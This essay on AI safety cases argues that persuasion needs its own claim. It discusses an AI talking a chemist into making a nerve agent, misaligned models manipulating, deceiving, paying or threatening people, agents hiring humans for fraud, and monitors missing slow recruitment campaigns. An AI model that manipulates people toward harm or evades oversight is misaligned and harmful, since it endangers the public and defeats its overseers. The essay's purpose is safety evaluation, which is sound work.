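# Does AI persuasion need its own safety claim, or do other inability claims already cover it?

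## Safety cases, inability claims and harm done through people

Developers of advanced AI models sometimes defend a release by arguing that the model lacks the skill to cause a disaster. Suppose a language model fails every test its developer sets on weapons and hacking. It cannot give a usable route to a nerve agent or break into a computer network, but it is very persuasive, and over some weeks of conversation it could convince a trained chemist to make the nerve agent for it. The developer has good evidence that the model cannot do the chemistry, but it is much less clear that this evidence covers what the model could persuade the chemist to do.

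One reply is that other inability claims already cover persuasion, since a chemist whom the model persuades still has to bring her own skill and equipment, and the model adds little to them. We can call this the reduction argument, because it reduces the danger of persuasion to dangers the developer has already tested for. It tries to rule out the persuasion route to harm, in which the model gets people to act and those people do the damage. Judging the argument requires some understanding of what developers mean when they call a model incapable.

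### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the practice to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where developers used to show that a product was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave developers little reason to think through the safety of the whole system, and safety cases developed as the alternative.

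A safety case has four parts. In the sketch that Buhl and colleagues give for an AI model, the scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The arguments are the claims that together imply the objective is met, and the evidence is whatever supports them, mostly test reports. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The one-in-ten-million figure is only an illustration, but with a limit anywhere near that low, a developer cannot leave out a route to disaster because it sounds far-fetched, and has to argue that its probability is low enough.

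Critics think safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write and check. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

### How an inability claim is built

An inability claim is a claim that a model could not cause a stated harm even if it, or its user, tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a diamond that is safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. The claim is meant to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer removed every restriction and published the model for anyone to download.

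The work starts with an unacceptable outcome, for example that terrorists use the model to develop a bioweapon. A red team (testers who take the attacker's side) then lists the strategies by which users or the model itself could bring that outcome about. From there the developer has five subclaims to establish:

1. The proxy tasks are good ones. Testing directly whether a model can build a weapon would be dangerous, so the red team designs a safe stand-in, chosen so that a model that fails it could not carry out the strategy.
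2. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training, here on examples of people doing the tasks. Without this step a model might fail only because the testers prompted it clumsily, or because it was hiding what it can do.
3. Fine-tuning really does bring the ability out. It may not, if the examples are too few or if the model would have succeeded by some other method than the one in the examples.
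4. The model stays incapable for as long as it is in use, although it may go on learning and users may modify it.
5. The red team was about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the model would be.

*Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* applies the same pattern to hacking, going from risk models to proxy tasks to test results. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a template for an inability argument. AISI calls it a proof of concept and says a full case would also need arguments about matters such as the developer's safety culture.

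An inability argument uses a proxy task that anything able to carry out a harmful strategy could also do. If the model cannot do the proxy task, it cannot carry out the strategy. The argument has to be made separately for each strategy. Failing a test of weapons chemistry is good evidence that a model cannot give a terrorist the recipe for a weapon, but the model could still find and recruit someone who already knows the recipe.

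Persuasion can make two of the argument's subclaims false. The fifth is false if nobody on the red team thought of recruiting a chemist, and the first is false if somebody did but the developer tested that route with chemistry questions. The reduction argument is meant to show that neither gap matters.

Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will miss things, so they recommend a margin of safety in which the developer shows that the model also fails easier versions of the dangerous task. A missed trick or a better prompt would then not be enough for the model to succeed at the dangerous task itself. This is sensible, but the margin applies only to the kind of task tested, and a model that is years away from competent weapons chemistry may already be competent at recruiting people.

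### Claims that rest on something other than inability

A control claim rests on safeguards: the model could do the harm, but monitoring, filters or isolation will stop it. A trustworthiness claim rests on the model's good behaviour: it could do the harm, but it reliably does not. (Clymer and colleagues have a fourth kind, deference, in which credible AI advisers vouch for the system.)

People do confuse inability with refusal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems (2026)* gives two examples of "intrinsic" arguments, one that a system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, the other that training makes the system refuse forbidden requests. Only the first is an inability claim. Refusal is a behaviour that a user may be able to undo with a clever prompt or some fine-tuning. If a model refuses to write a manipulative letter, that does not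 show that its letter would be unpersuasive.

The distinction has become more pressing as models have improved. Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as strong evidence but expected them to scale poorly. They expected a system that could automate half of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to have some of the dangerous abilities that such arguments rule out. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on Anthropic's pilot risk report for Claude Opus 4, Bowman (2025) said that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" if they are not monitored. Anthropic has also published hypothetical sketches of safety cases for a later level of capability, at which models might become the primary source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks.

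A safety case for a current model will therefore probably combine inability claims for some skills with safeguards for others. The reduction argument can rely only on the inability claims. If a developer admits that its model can hack and relies on monitoring to prevent hacking, it can't cite a lack of hacking skill to address the worry that the model might talk an engineer into helping.

### Whether the chemist's act counts as the model's harm

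Clymer and colleagues say that an AI system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe happens and "would have been unlikely to occur without the direct involvement" of the AI. They define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Under this definition, a defender of the model cannot exclude the deaths from the model's safety case by arguing that the chemist caused them.

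Before the conversations the chemist had a job and no plan to poison anyone, so the attack was unlikely without the model. The model's involvement was direct in the ordinary sense, since it held the conversations. I don't think "direct" also requires that no free human choice come between the model and the deaths, but this is open to argument because Clymer and colleagues do not define the word.

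It would also exclude misuse, where a person uses the model to do harm. A terrorist who follows a model's recipe makes a free choice too, but Clymer and colleagues list misuse among the ways AI can cause a catastrophe. They also list AI systems acting on their own and combinations of the two, such as AI systems that collaborate with bad actors to develop weapons of mass destruction.

The definition leaves out people to whom the model made no difference. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot in December 2021 that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. "That's very wise," it replied. Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and according to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Krook thinks that a human who had said the same things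 would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because in English law encouragement need not be substantial. The safety-case definition is stricter, because it covers only harm that would have been unlikely without the model. It is hard to know whether Chail's attempt meets that condition, since he was mentally ill and intent on the killing.

The chemist's story could result from misuse or from misalignment, which is harm from a model pursuing ends its developer did not intend. In a misuse case, a user who wants a nerve agent tells the model to find him a chemist, and the model wins the chemist over with patience and charm that the user lacks. If the model is misaligned, no one wants the nerve agent until the model talks someone into it. An inability claim has to cover both cases because the red team is supposed to list the strategies of both users and AI systems.

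Given all this, persuasion has an oddly small place in the paper that set the pattern. Its table of example threats has three rows: terrorists who ask a chatbot for a bioweapon cookbook, AI systems that survive and copy themselves on the internet while accumulating money, and AI systems that break into a laboratory's servers to steal the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of more powerful ones. None of the rows involves a model persuading anyone. One proxy task comes close, opening an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for hiring people to do small online jobs. But it belongs to the row about making money, and Clymer and colleagues do not specify whether the model would hire people or do the jobs itself.

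They label the table as illustrative, so the lack of a row for persuasion is no evidence that they thought it harmless. In their appendix, they warn that erasing dangerous knowledge from a model is not enough, because the model might persuade developers or other people to help it, and the skills for that may be impossible to remove without damaging its general reasoning. They also report a survey of thirty people, of whom 17% said they would not report a misaligned AI system that threatened to make them suffer later. Two said they would help a powerful misaligned system by stealing a thumb drive from a company office. Thirty people's answers to hypothetical questions are very weak evidence of what anyone would do, but they are a reason to add persuasion to the table.

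### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and payment

Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems (2023)* notes that even "manipulation" has no consensus definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation (2026)* offers a workable scheme. It defines persuasion as any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is the harmful part of persuasion, which deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and the person's autonomy. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

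*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics (2024)*, a review of the field, nests the terms in the same way. *Inter-Agent Influence (2026)*, which is about AI agents influencing one another, instead places deception alongside persuasion, on the grounds that deception takes different abilities: spotting what the target cannot check and keeping a false story consistent. This matters for testing because, if the abilities do differ, a low score for honest argument is little evidence of how well a model can lie.

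Payment fits none of these definitions well. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI (2024)* describes coercion as offering "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of bodily harm, but an ordinary fee is not irresistible. Krook points out that an AI agent (a model that can take actions as well as write text) with a credit card and a login to a labour-hire site can hire people, who may not know what the job is for.

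In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 tasks publicly open to them on one day in February 2026 on RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people. The median price was $25 a worker. They classed some of the 303 tasks as identity impersonation and credential fraud. They also found that 99 tasks came through software connections rather than the ordinary website, but note that this does not prove an AI was acting alone, since a person can use such a connection too. Their clearest evidence is of human operators automating abuse, and they have only suggestive cases of misaligned agents.

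A model could get a chemist to make a lethal compound in several ways. It might argue her into a cause, or exploit her loneliness until she will do anything to keep the conversation going. It might tell her that the compound is a reference sample for a detector laboratory, or commission the synthesis at her usual rate without giving a reason. All four count in a safety case, because a catastrophe is AI-caused if the deaths were unlikely without the model, whatever the chemist's reasons for acting. A developer who tests only for persuasive argument has not ruled out the other three, and a model that argues badly may still be able to pay her. "Persuasion" in "persuasion route" therefore covers any means by which a model gets a person to act, including threats.

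### Who has to answer the question

The people who write safety cases, usually the developer's own staff, are the first to face the question of whether persuasion needs its own claim. They must either give persuasion its own branch, with its own proxy tasks, or write a paragraph explaining why the chemistry and hacking results already cover it. The paragraph takes far less work, which is a reason to examine its argument closely.

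Reviewers, whether inside or outside the company, have the difficult job of noticing what a safety case leaves out. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's warning that safety arguments often omit important threats and that evaluators may not notice. They cite a similar concern from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They propose that outside experts write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, for decision-makers to read alongside the developer's safety case. A risk case for the model in the example would presumably start with the chemist.

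Regulators, or a company's board where no regulator has authority, must then decide whether the argument is good enough. Buhl and colleagues hold that a developer who shows that its model falls below the capability thresholds in its own safety framework must also justify those thresholds and explain why a model below them is safe enough to deploy. The thresholds are the levels of ability at which the company has promised further safeguards. If a framework has no threshold for persuasion, a regulator can ask for a written explanation, and the reduction argument is the obvious answer.

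## Setting out the argument that persuasion adds nothing new

Developers who give the regulator the reduction argument are right that persuading a chemist does not make her a better chemist, but their conclusion needs one more premise, which they rarely state.

### The premises

A person's means are the skills, tools, money, access and authority she needs to carry out a harmful act. Uplift is the increase in her chance of success that comes from using the model, compared with the other help she could get. In these terms the reduction argument has three premises:

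1. **Means.** A persuaded person can do only what her own means and the model's help allow.
2. **Help.** The other inability claims show that the model's help gives little uplift.
3. **Willingness.** The model does not change how many people are prepared to attempt the act, or what kind of people they are.

So the persuasion route adds little to the danger.

No one seems to have published the full argument, though parts of it appear in writing on other subjects. The means premise has good support. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can produce propaganda at scale but still needs an audience and a platform to have much political influence. Similarly, good laboratory guidance does not replace biological materials and physical experiments. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews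 with the group that synthesised poliovirus, which suggest that repeating the work is slow and hard even for virologists who know the system.

The help premise rests on the developer's own test results, and we can grant it for now.

Persuasion could make the willingness premise false. If each willing person is about as dangerous as before, the total danger stays the same only if the number of willing people also stays about the same. Writers on AI and terrorism tend to take that number as given, because they worry about what AI will do for people who are already malicious. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning that a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". An article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, questions the assumption that a would-be attacker's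 ability to use such weapons will always lag behind his intent. In both cases, AI gives skills to people who already intend harm. A persuasive AI could instead make people who already have those skills willing to use them for harm.

### Counting expected successes

A simple model makes the gap easier to see:

expected successes a year = the sum, over groups of people, of N × a × s

N is the number of people in a group, a is the chance that a member attempts the act in a given year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The sum runs over groups because a and s differ greatly between, for example, a professional chemist and a teenager.

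Suppose, as an invented example, that a single group of 10,000 people has the relevant training, each has a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt in a year, and one attempt in twenty succeeds. The expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.000001 × 0.05 = 0.0005 a year, or one every 2,000 years on average. If a model raises the chance of an attempt (a) tenfold by persuasion and teaches nobody anything, the expected number rises to 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. A study comparing the success of people working with and without the model would find no difference, because the chance that an attempt succeeds (s) is still 0.05.

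In this example, a tenfold increase in attempts takes them from one a century to one a decade, so the model has to persuade only nine more people a century, from a profession of 10,000.

We can separate the two effects. Let a and s be the values without the model, and a′ and s′ the values with it. The increase for one group is then

N(a′s′ − as) = N × a′ × (s′ − s) + N × s × (a′ − a)

The part containing (s′ − s) is the contribution of the model's help, which tests of chemistry and hacking are meant to bound. It is zero if the model gives no uplift. The part containing (a′ − a) is the contribution of persuasion. It depends on the person's own chance of success and the change in her willingness, but not on the model's technical skill.

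A 20% rise in a does exactly as much damage as a 20% rise in s, so a developer has no reason to demand evidence about one and assume the other. The tolerances can be tight, too. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit was one chance in ten million a year, and the increase in the invented example, 0.0045 a year, is 45,000 times that. (A limit this low is just as hard on s, and no practical test of such rare events could show that a model meets it.)

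### How published risk models treat willingness

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, do put the willingness premise in print. Clymer also led the 2024 paper on safety cases, but this one is about a model that could give dangerous help and a developer that relies on safeguards to withhold it. Its risk estimate has the form

R = A × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

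where A is the expected number of attempts a year (N × a in the notation above) and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The integral gives the average chance of success: p(t) is a novice's chance after spending time t on the attempt, and f(t) describes how much time novices are prepared to spend. The uplift from the AI assistant is R with the assistant minus R without it.

A is the same on both sides of that subtraction, so if the assistant does not change the chance of success, its uplift is zero however large A is. The paper explicitly assumes that a fixed number of attempts occur each year and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. It also says that some of its assumptions are false but that all of them can be made conservative.

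Choosing a conservative value for the number of attempts, A, is harder than it sounds. A high A changes nothing if the difference it multiplies is zero. To allow for persuasion, the developer would need a larger A for the world with the assistant than for the world without it.

The persuaded chemist also falls outside this model because it covers only novices, whom the paper defines as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A separate claim is that helping novices along one particular path is the only way the assistant could push risk over the threshold, and this rests on expert assessment of the dangerous-capability tests. A real safety case could treat the whole question of persuasion as part of that one claim, without addressing it directly.

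*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) comes closest to estimating N × a × s with real quantities. The report, written for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk that one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti first estimates how many people could make the virus and get past practical obstacles such as the screening of DNA orders: about 22,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 100,000 with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 49,000 others. He then applies a "radicalization rate", the chance that such a person puts in at least a month's work towards an attack in a given year. He sets this at 0.3 per million for those with doctorates, 0.03 per million for those with bachelor's degrees and 0.01 per million for everyone else. These rates are judgements, and his 90% range for those with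 doctorates runs from a tenth of the estimate to ten times it.

Righetti allows willingness to change. In one scenario, AI coaching raises the share of bachelor's graduates who can synthesise influenza from 1% to 11%. He doubles the radicalization rate for the two less-trained groups, because better odds of success would tempt more people to try, and leaves the rate for people with doctorates at 0.3 per million. Willingness rises in this scenario only because ability does, so an AI model that gave no technical help would not change it.

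His figures can also be used to estimate the effect of persuasion alone. Multiplying and adding across the groups gives about 0.010 capable attempts a year, of which people with doctorates contribute 0.0066. If a model raised their rate tenfold and changed nothing else, the total would be about 0.069, roughly seven times as high. In Righetti's coaching scenario, the annual chance of an epidemic also rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. On these numbers, a model that persuaded one extra capable biologist to make an attempt about every 17 years would be as dangerous as one that could teach virology to millions of graduates. The tenfold rise is an assumption, and Righetti does not claim that any model could produce it, but a test of biological knowledge would not detect a model's ability to do so.

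The calculation gives this result because a small group of capable people accounts for so much of the baseline risk. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, find something similar with a more abstract model, in which an actor has to complete a chain of steps to carry out an attack. A few actors are very powerful and most are weak. If an attack happens, the likely perpetrator is one of the powerful few, although weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls. The willingness premise therefore has to mention the kind of people as well as the number. An AI model could raise the risk without changing the total number of willing people, if more of those people were experts.

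Persuasion can also raise s without teaching anyone anything, because s depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of those willing to put in one month, about 32% would go on for three months and 8% for a year. Yet when he combines the median answers from a survey of experts, people who put in at least a year account for 63% of laboratory successes among bachelor's graduates. A model that kept discouraged people going would raise their chance of success, but a three-month study of laboratory skill would not measure that effect.

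### Where the argument holds

If s is zero for everyone the model can reach, no amount of persuasion matters. CSIS notes that AI may help with parts of nuclear weapons development but does not let an ordinary person build a bomb at home. Even if a model persuaded a million ordinary people to want a bomb, none of them would get one.

The condition covers everyone the model can reach, though, and the most capable of them matters most. Showing that novices still fail with the model's help bounds s only for novices. To use this result against the persuasion route, the developer must also show that nobody with better means would succeed, or that the model could not reach such a person. That may be possible for a weapon that needs material only governments hold, at least if the model can't reach the officials who control the material. It is not possible for the nerve agent, because we assumed that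 the chemist can make it.

The argument would also hold if *a* could not change because no model could talk anyone into such a thing. That may be true of some acts and some people, but the developer would need evidence about persuasion to show it.

### What it means for other tests to cover persuasion

The other inability claims cover persuasion if no possible model could fail all of their proxy tasks and still cause the harm by persuading people. A single counterexample would refute this, even if it isn't the model the developer is about to release.

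Some inability claims cover others. A model that can't write any working code can't write a computer worm, because a worm is working code. Inability in chemistry doesn't rule out persuasion in the same way, because it is logically possible for a model to get every chemistry question wrong and still persuade a chemist.

A defender may fairly object that "possible" is too generous. A safety case does not have to rule out a model that no realistic training could produce. So the useful question is whether a developer could actually end up with a counterexample, and there are at least six ways it might:

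- **Recruited experts.** The model persuades people who already have the missing skill, much as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo drew in scientists. Here a rises in a group where s is already high.
- **Mass ordinary action.** The harm comes from a great many people each doing something easy, such as emptying their bank accounts on the same morning. Nobody needs technical help.
- **Plans and knowledge.** The model tells a willing person which target to choose or which of her existing skills would do the most damage, and no test of chemistry or hacking asked for that.
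- **Coordination.** The model divides the work among people none of whom could do it alone. N × a × s handles this badly because it treats attempts as separate, and Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues likewise assume that attempts are independent.
- **Access.** The persuaded person already holds a key, a password or an office. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines an AI convincing a politician, over a month, that his longtime adviser is secretly working against him. The politician needs no new skill to stop trusting the adviser.
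- **Added resources.** People give the model money, equipment or accounts, and it can then do tasks that it failed when it worked alone.

If even one of these works, the developer needs separate evidence about persuasion, though that evidence might be reassuring. An evaluator might test hacking before persuasion because hacking looks closer to causing a disaster, but testing it first would not make the hacking results cover persuasion.

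### The version that relies on general ability

Another argument leads to the same conclusion without the willingness premise. Under this argument, a persuasive enough model could raise a, but persuasion that strong needs broad general ability, which the other tests would detect. For example, on this view, a model that is bad at chemistry can't be persuasive enough to talk chemists into mass murder.

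No author seems to have published this version in full either, but its main premise appears in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page responds to an idea once floated by senior people in AI, which was to build a very persuasive AI and use it only to talk politicians into banning dangerous AI development. It argues that such an AI would be dangerous, because superhuman persuasion probably requires modelling people in detail, foreseeing many possible reactions and steering towards an unlikely one, even when listeners know the AI's reputation and are on their guard. According to the page, an AI with those abilities could use them on other problems, just as an AI that learned to drive red cars could also drive blue ones.

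The safety argument is that a model without the other dangerous abilities can't be dangerously persuasive either, because persuasion requires general ability. But that premise is about an AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. To cause harm through persuasion, a model needs to convince only a few people out of a large number, and it can concentrate on those who are lonely, angry or already half convinced. Human recruiters manage this without knowing any weapons chemistry. So the level of persuasion that matters for a safety case may be well below the level that requires general ability.

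*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* gives some support to the general-ability version of the argument, because the AIs it describes outperform people at every remote job, and no developer could claim that such systems lacked technical skill. But they persuade by fairly ordinary means. Officials believe the AI because its advice has been good before. The AI also influences what they read, and can stress some of the evidence and omit the rest. To do this, a model would have to be useful in the official's job, which does not obviously require skill in chemistry or in breaking into networks.

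Fine-tuning is another difficulty, because an inability claim has to hold for modified models too. Someone could train a model on persuasive conversations alone. If that made it much more persuasive but no better at chemistry, weakness at chemistry would no longer be good evidence of weakness at persuasion.

If the link is real, a model would start to pass the chemistry tests as it became dangerously persuasive, and the developer would respond by filtering chemistry questions. Those filters would not stop the model from befriending a chemist who asks it nothing about chemistry. The general-ability version of the argument therefore helps only if the developer also treats passing the chemistry tests as a warning about persuasion.

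### The comparison with human recruiters

Defenders of the reduction argument can reply that the world already has many recruiters, including sects, terrorist groups and persuasive friends. We measure uplift in chemistry against textbooks and search engines, so we should measure persuasion against the people who already do it. If turning chemists into poisoners were easy, someone would already be doing it. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers related support for the view that willing people are not scarce. It argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, and that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was not.

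It is right to compare the model with human recruiters, because any estimate of a based on past attempts already includes their work, and only the increase above it counts against the model. It is much less clear that willing people are plentiful. Righetti reports that almost all the experts he consulted thought the wish to start an epidemic was exceptionally rare. Both views could be right about different groups, since there may be many untrained people who would like to cause a catastrophe but very few virologists who would.

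A human recruiter has limited time and risks arrest whenever he approaches a stranger. A model could talk to thousands of people at once and go back to the few who respond. Many models will try, since *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that many leading ones were willing to argue for dangerous positions without anyone bypassing their safeguards. But a human recruiter can meet people, bring them into a group and check whether they are serious, and it is hard to know how much of his success depends on that.

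Some evidence suggests personal contact is not always necessary. According to a study that Righetti cites, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and about half involved people inspired by the movement but with no connection to a group. Wars and news coverage also changed over that period, so the rise does not measure the effect of remote persuasion. But it shows that the number of attempts can triple within a few years, so treating a as a constant is risky.

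To support this reply, a developer has to estimate how much its model would add to what human recruiters already achieve. Chemistry scores cannot provide that estimate, so the developer would need evidence about persuasion and would then be making a separate claim about it.

### Whether slow campaigns leave time to respond

The other common reply is that persuasion takes time. It may take weeks to win someone over and months to make a weapon, so the developer can notice and step in. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues allow their hypothetical developer one month to fix a dangerous deployment, a figure they call arbitrary. In one of their simulations, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the safeguards suddenly stop working, so a fix within one month would be soon enough.

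The 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues offers a way to put numbers on this. It considers AI systems acting on their own, and a developer that withdraws them all at the first clear attempt it catches. Harm then occurs only if an attempt succeeds before any attempt is caught. If attempts were independent, the chance of that would be

P(success) ÷ (P(caught) + P(success))

Suppose, for illustration, that one approach in a thousand ends in catastrophe and one in ten is reported to the developer. The chance of catastrophe before the developer finds out is then about 1%. The reply is strongest here, because most people would refuse if a chatbot asked them to make a nerve agent, and some would complain.

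However, a competent recruiter would not start by mentioning the nerve agent, and the conversation might contain nothing worth reporting for the first six weeks. The warning in the 2025 simulation comes from red-teamers searching for ways around the safeguards, who would have no reason to look at an ordinary friendship. The three-month delay also depends on the attackers being novices who need a long time to succeed, and on the number of attempts staying constant. A trained chemist might need much less time, and an official with the right password might need only an afternoon.

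The reply also turns the inability claim into a control claim, because safety now depends on the developer noticing the campaign and withdrawing the model. A developer that had published the model for download could do neither. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers may reasonably rely on monitoring, but it would need to show that its monitors can recognise recruitment while the conversation still looks harmless.

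## Finding where a developer's framework places persuasion

A reviewer looking for evidence about persuasion should start with the safety framework, where the developer sets its capability thresholds. The developer may have given persuasion its own threshold, included it in the threshold for another ability, or left it out.

Headings don't reliably show which of these a company has done. It can name manipulation as a risk without committing to test for it. It can also have no heading for persuasion but include social engineering (deceiving or pressuring people into giving up information or access) in the definition of another risk. So the reviewer has to search the whole document, including any change log, and then check what the company must do before a release. If no test result could delay the release, a heading on persuasion doesn't support the safety case.

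### OpenAI's five criteria

Persuasion was a tracked category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). In April 2025 the company replaced that document with version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and now tracks only biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk has to meet five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
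2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or for that cost, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it.

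The company says it dropped persuasion because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and many of them need society-wide solutions. It does not name the criterion they fail. It seems to have been thinking mainly of politics, since its examples include its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and its support for state laws on labelling where content came from.

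The decision is defensible for political persuasion, because propaganda existed long before 2021 and a campaign to shift public opinion usually works slowly enough for other people to respond. But the criteria give a different result when a model persuades a chemist to make a nerve agent.

The "net new" criterion covers scale, cost and the kind of actor as well as the outcome, so using AI to recruit chemists could meet it even though sects recruited chemists without AI. In 2021 a lone user with no charm could not have held patient conversations with a thousand chemists for the price of a subscription. OpenAI's biological category depends on the same allowance, because expert teams could make biological weapons long before 2021, but a novice making one would be new.

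"Instantaneous or irremediable" describes the outcome, however long the preparation takes. Persuading the chemist may take weeks, but the nerve agent would harm people at once. Building a biological weapon is also slow, and OpenAI still tracks that capability.

The chemist's case is weakest on the "measurable" criterion. No one can ethically test whether a model can talk chemists into murder, and a safer test might not track that ability closely. But OpenAI could have put persuasion in its Research Categories, which include abilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. It put nuclear weapons there, while saying that nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting.

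The blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The post quotes the 2023 definition of Critical persuasion, which was content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. thezvi accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but thinks OpenAI should still track an ability that strong. The post also reports a recommendation from o3, an OpenAI model, to bring persuasion back as at least a research category. The suggestion is sensible, though a model's output is not much evidence about what its maker's policy should be.

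The complaint is fair, but restoring the 2023 threshold would not be enough, because a model that convinces one chemist in 10,000 falls far below that threshold.

### What OpenAI put in its place

OpenAI's announcement of version 2, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists three other ways of handling persuasion: the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of them is an inability claim. The campaigning limits do not apply to the chemist's case, and an investigation can begin only when someone notices signs of misuse.

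The Model Spec is more directly relevant to her, since a model that followed it would presumably not recruit poisoners. OpenAI updated it on 29 October 2026 and made honesty and human agency two of its five core values. But according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. A developer can't use a rule as evidence of how a model behaves when it reports that the model does not fully follow that rule.

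OpenAI's framework still covers some persuasion under a research category called Long-range Autonomy. This is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that amounts to a serious attack, such as a cyberattack, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Persuasion counts here as one step in an attack that the model carries out itself. This partly applies the reduction argument, since OpenAI expects to catch deception, such as tricking a help-desk worker, by looking at the whole attack.

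That is reasonable for the help-desk worker, but the definition requires that no human direct the model, so it excludes cases where a user tells the model to find him a chemist. The definition also describes the model carrying out the attack, and it is unclear whether it would apply if the model only talked and the chemist did everything else. Because this is a research category, OpenAI has not set a level of social engineering at which it must act.

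The same document includes possible arguments that a misaligned model is safe, such as that it cannot carry out tasks autonomously or that it has no output channel through which to cause harm. But a model that can't complete a task alone may be able to get someone to complete it, and for a chatbot the conversation is itself an output channel.

Version 2 also treats misalignment unevenly. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, which is correct for OpenAI's table of thresholds. There, a High rating in cybersecurity requires such safeguards for large-scale internal use, while a High rating in biology requires only security controls and safeguards against misuse. The entry for Long-range Autonomy seems to go further, because it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever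 a model is High in any tracked category. A reviewer should ask whether OpenAI applied the table's requirements or this broader one, especially if the concern is a misaligned model recruiting a biologist.

### A second OpenAI framework, and a promised revision

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A reviewer who read only the contents page would conclude that OpenAI now tests persuasion separately.

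It makes no such commitment. The document sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The definition opens with "the strategic distortion of human behavior", which might cover the chemist, but the examples are influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion, and none of them fits her case.

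Her case might not fit under loss of control either. That category includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. If a model threatened an engineer, that could count as extortion, but it is much less clear where befriending him would belong.

The legal framework does use a lower bar for harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. If the chemist's attack killed 100 people, it would meet that bar but fall far short of the one in the Preparedness Framework. A reviewer needs both documents, since OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it published the legal framework.

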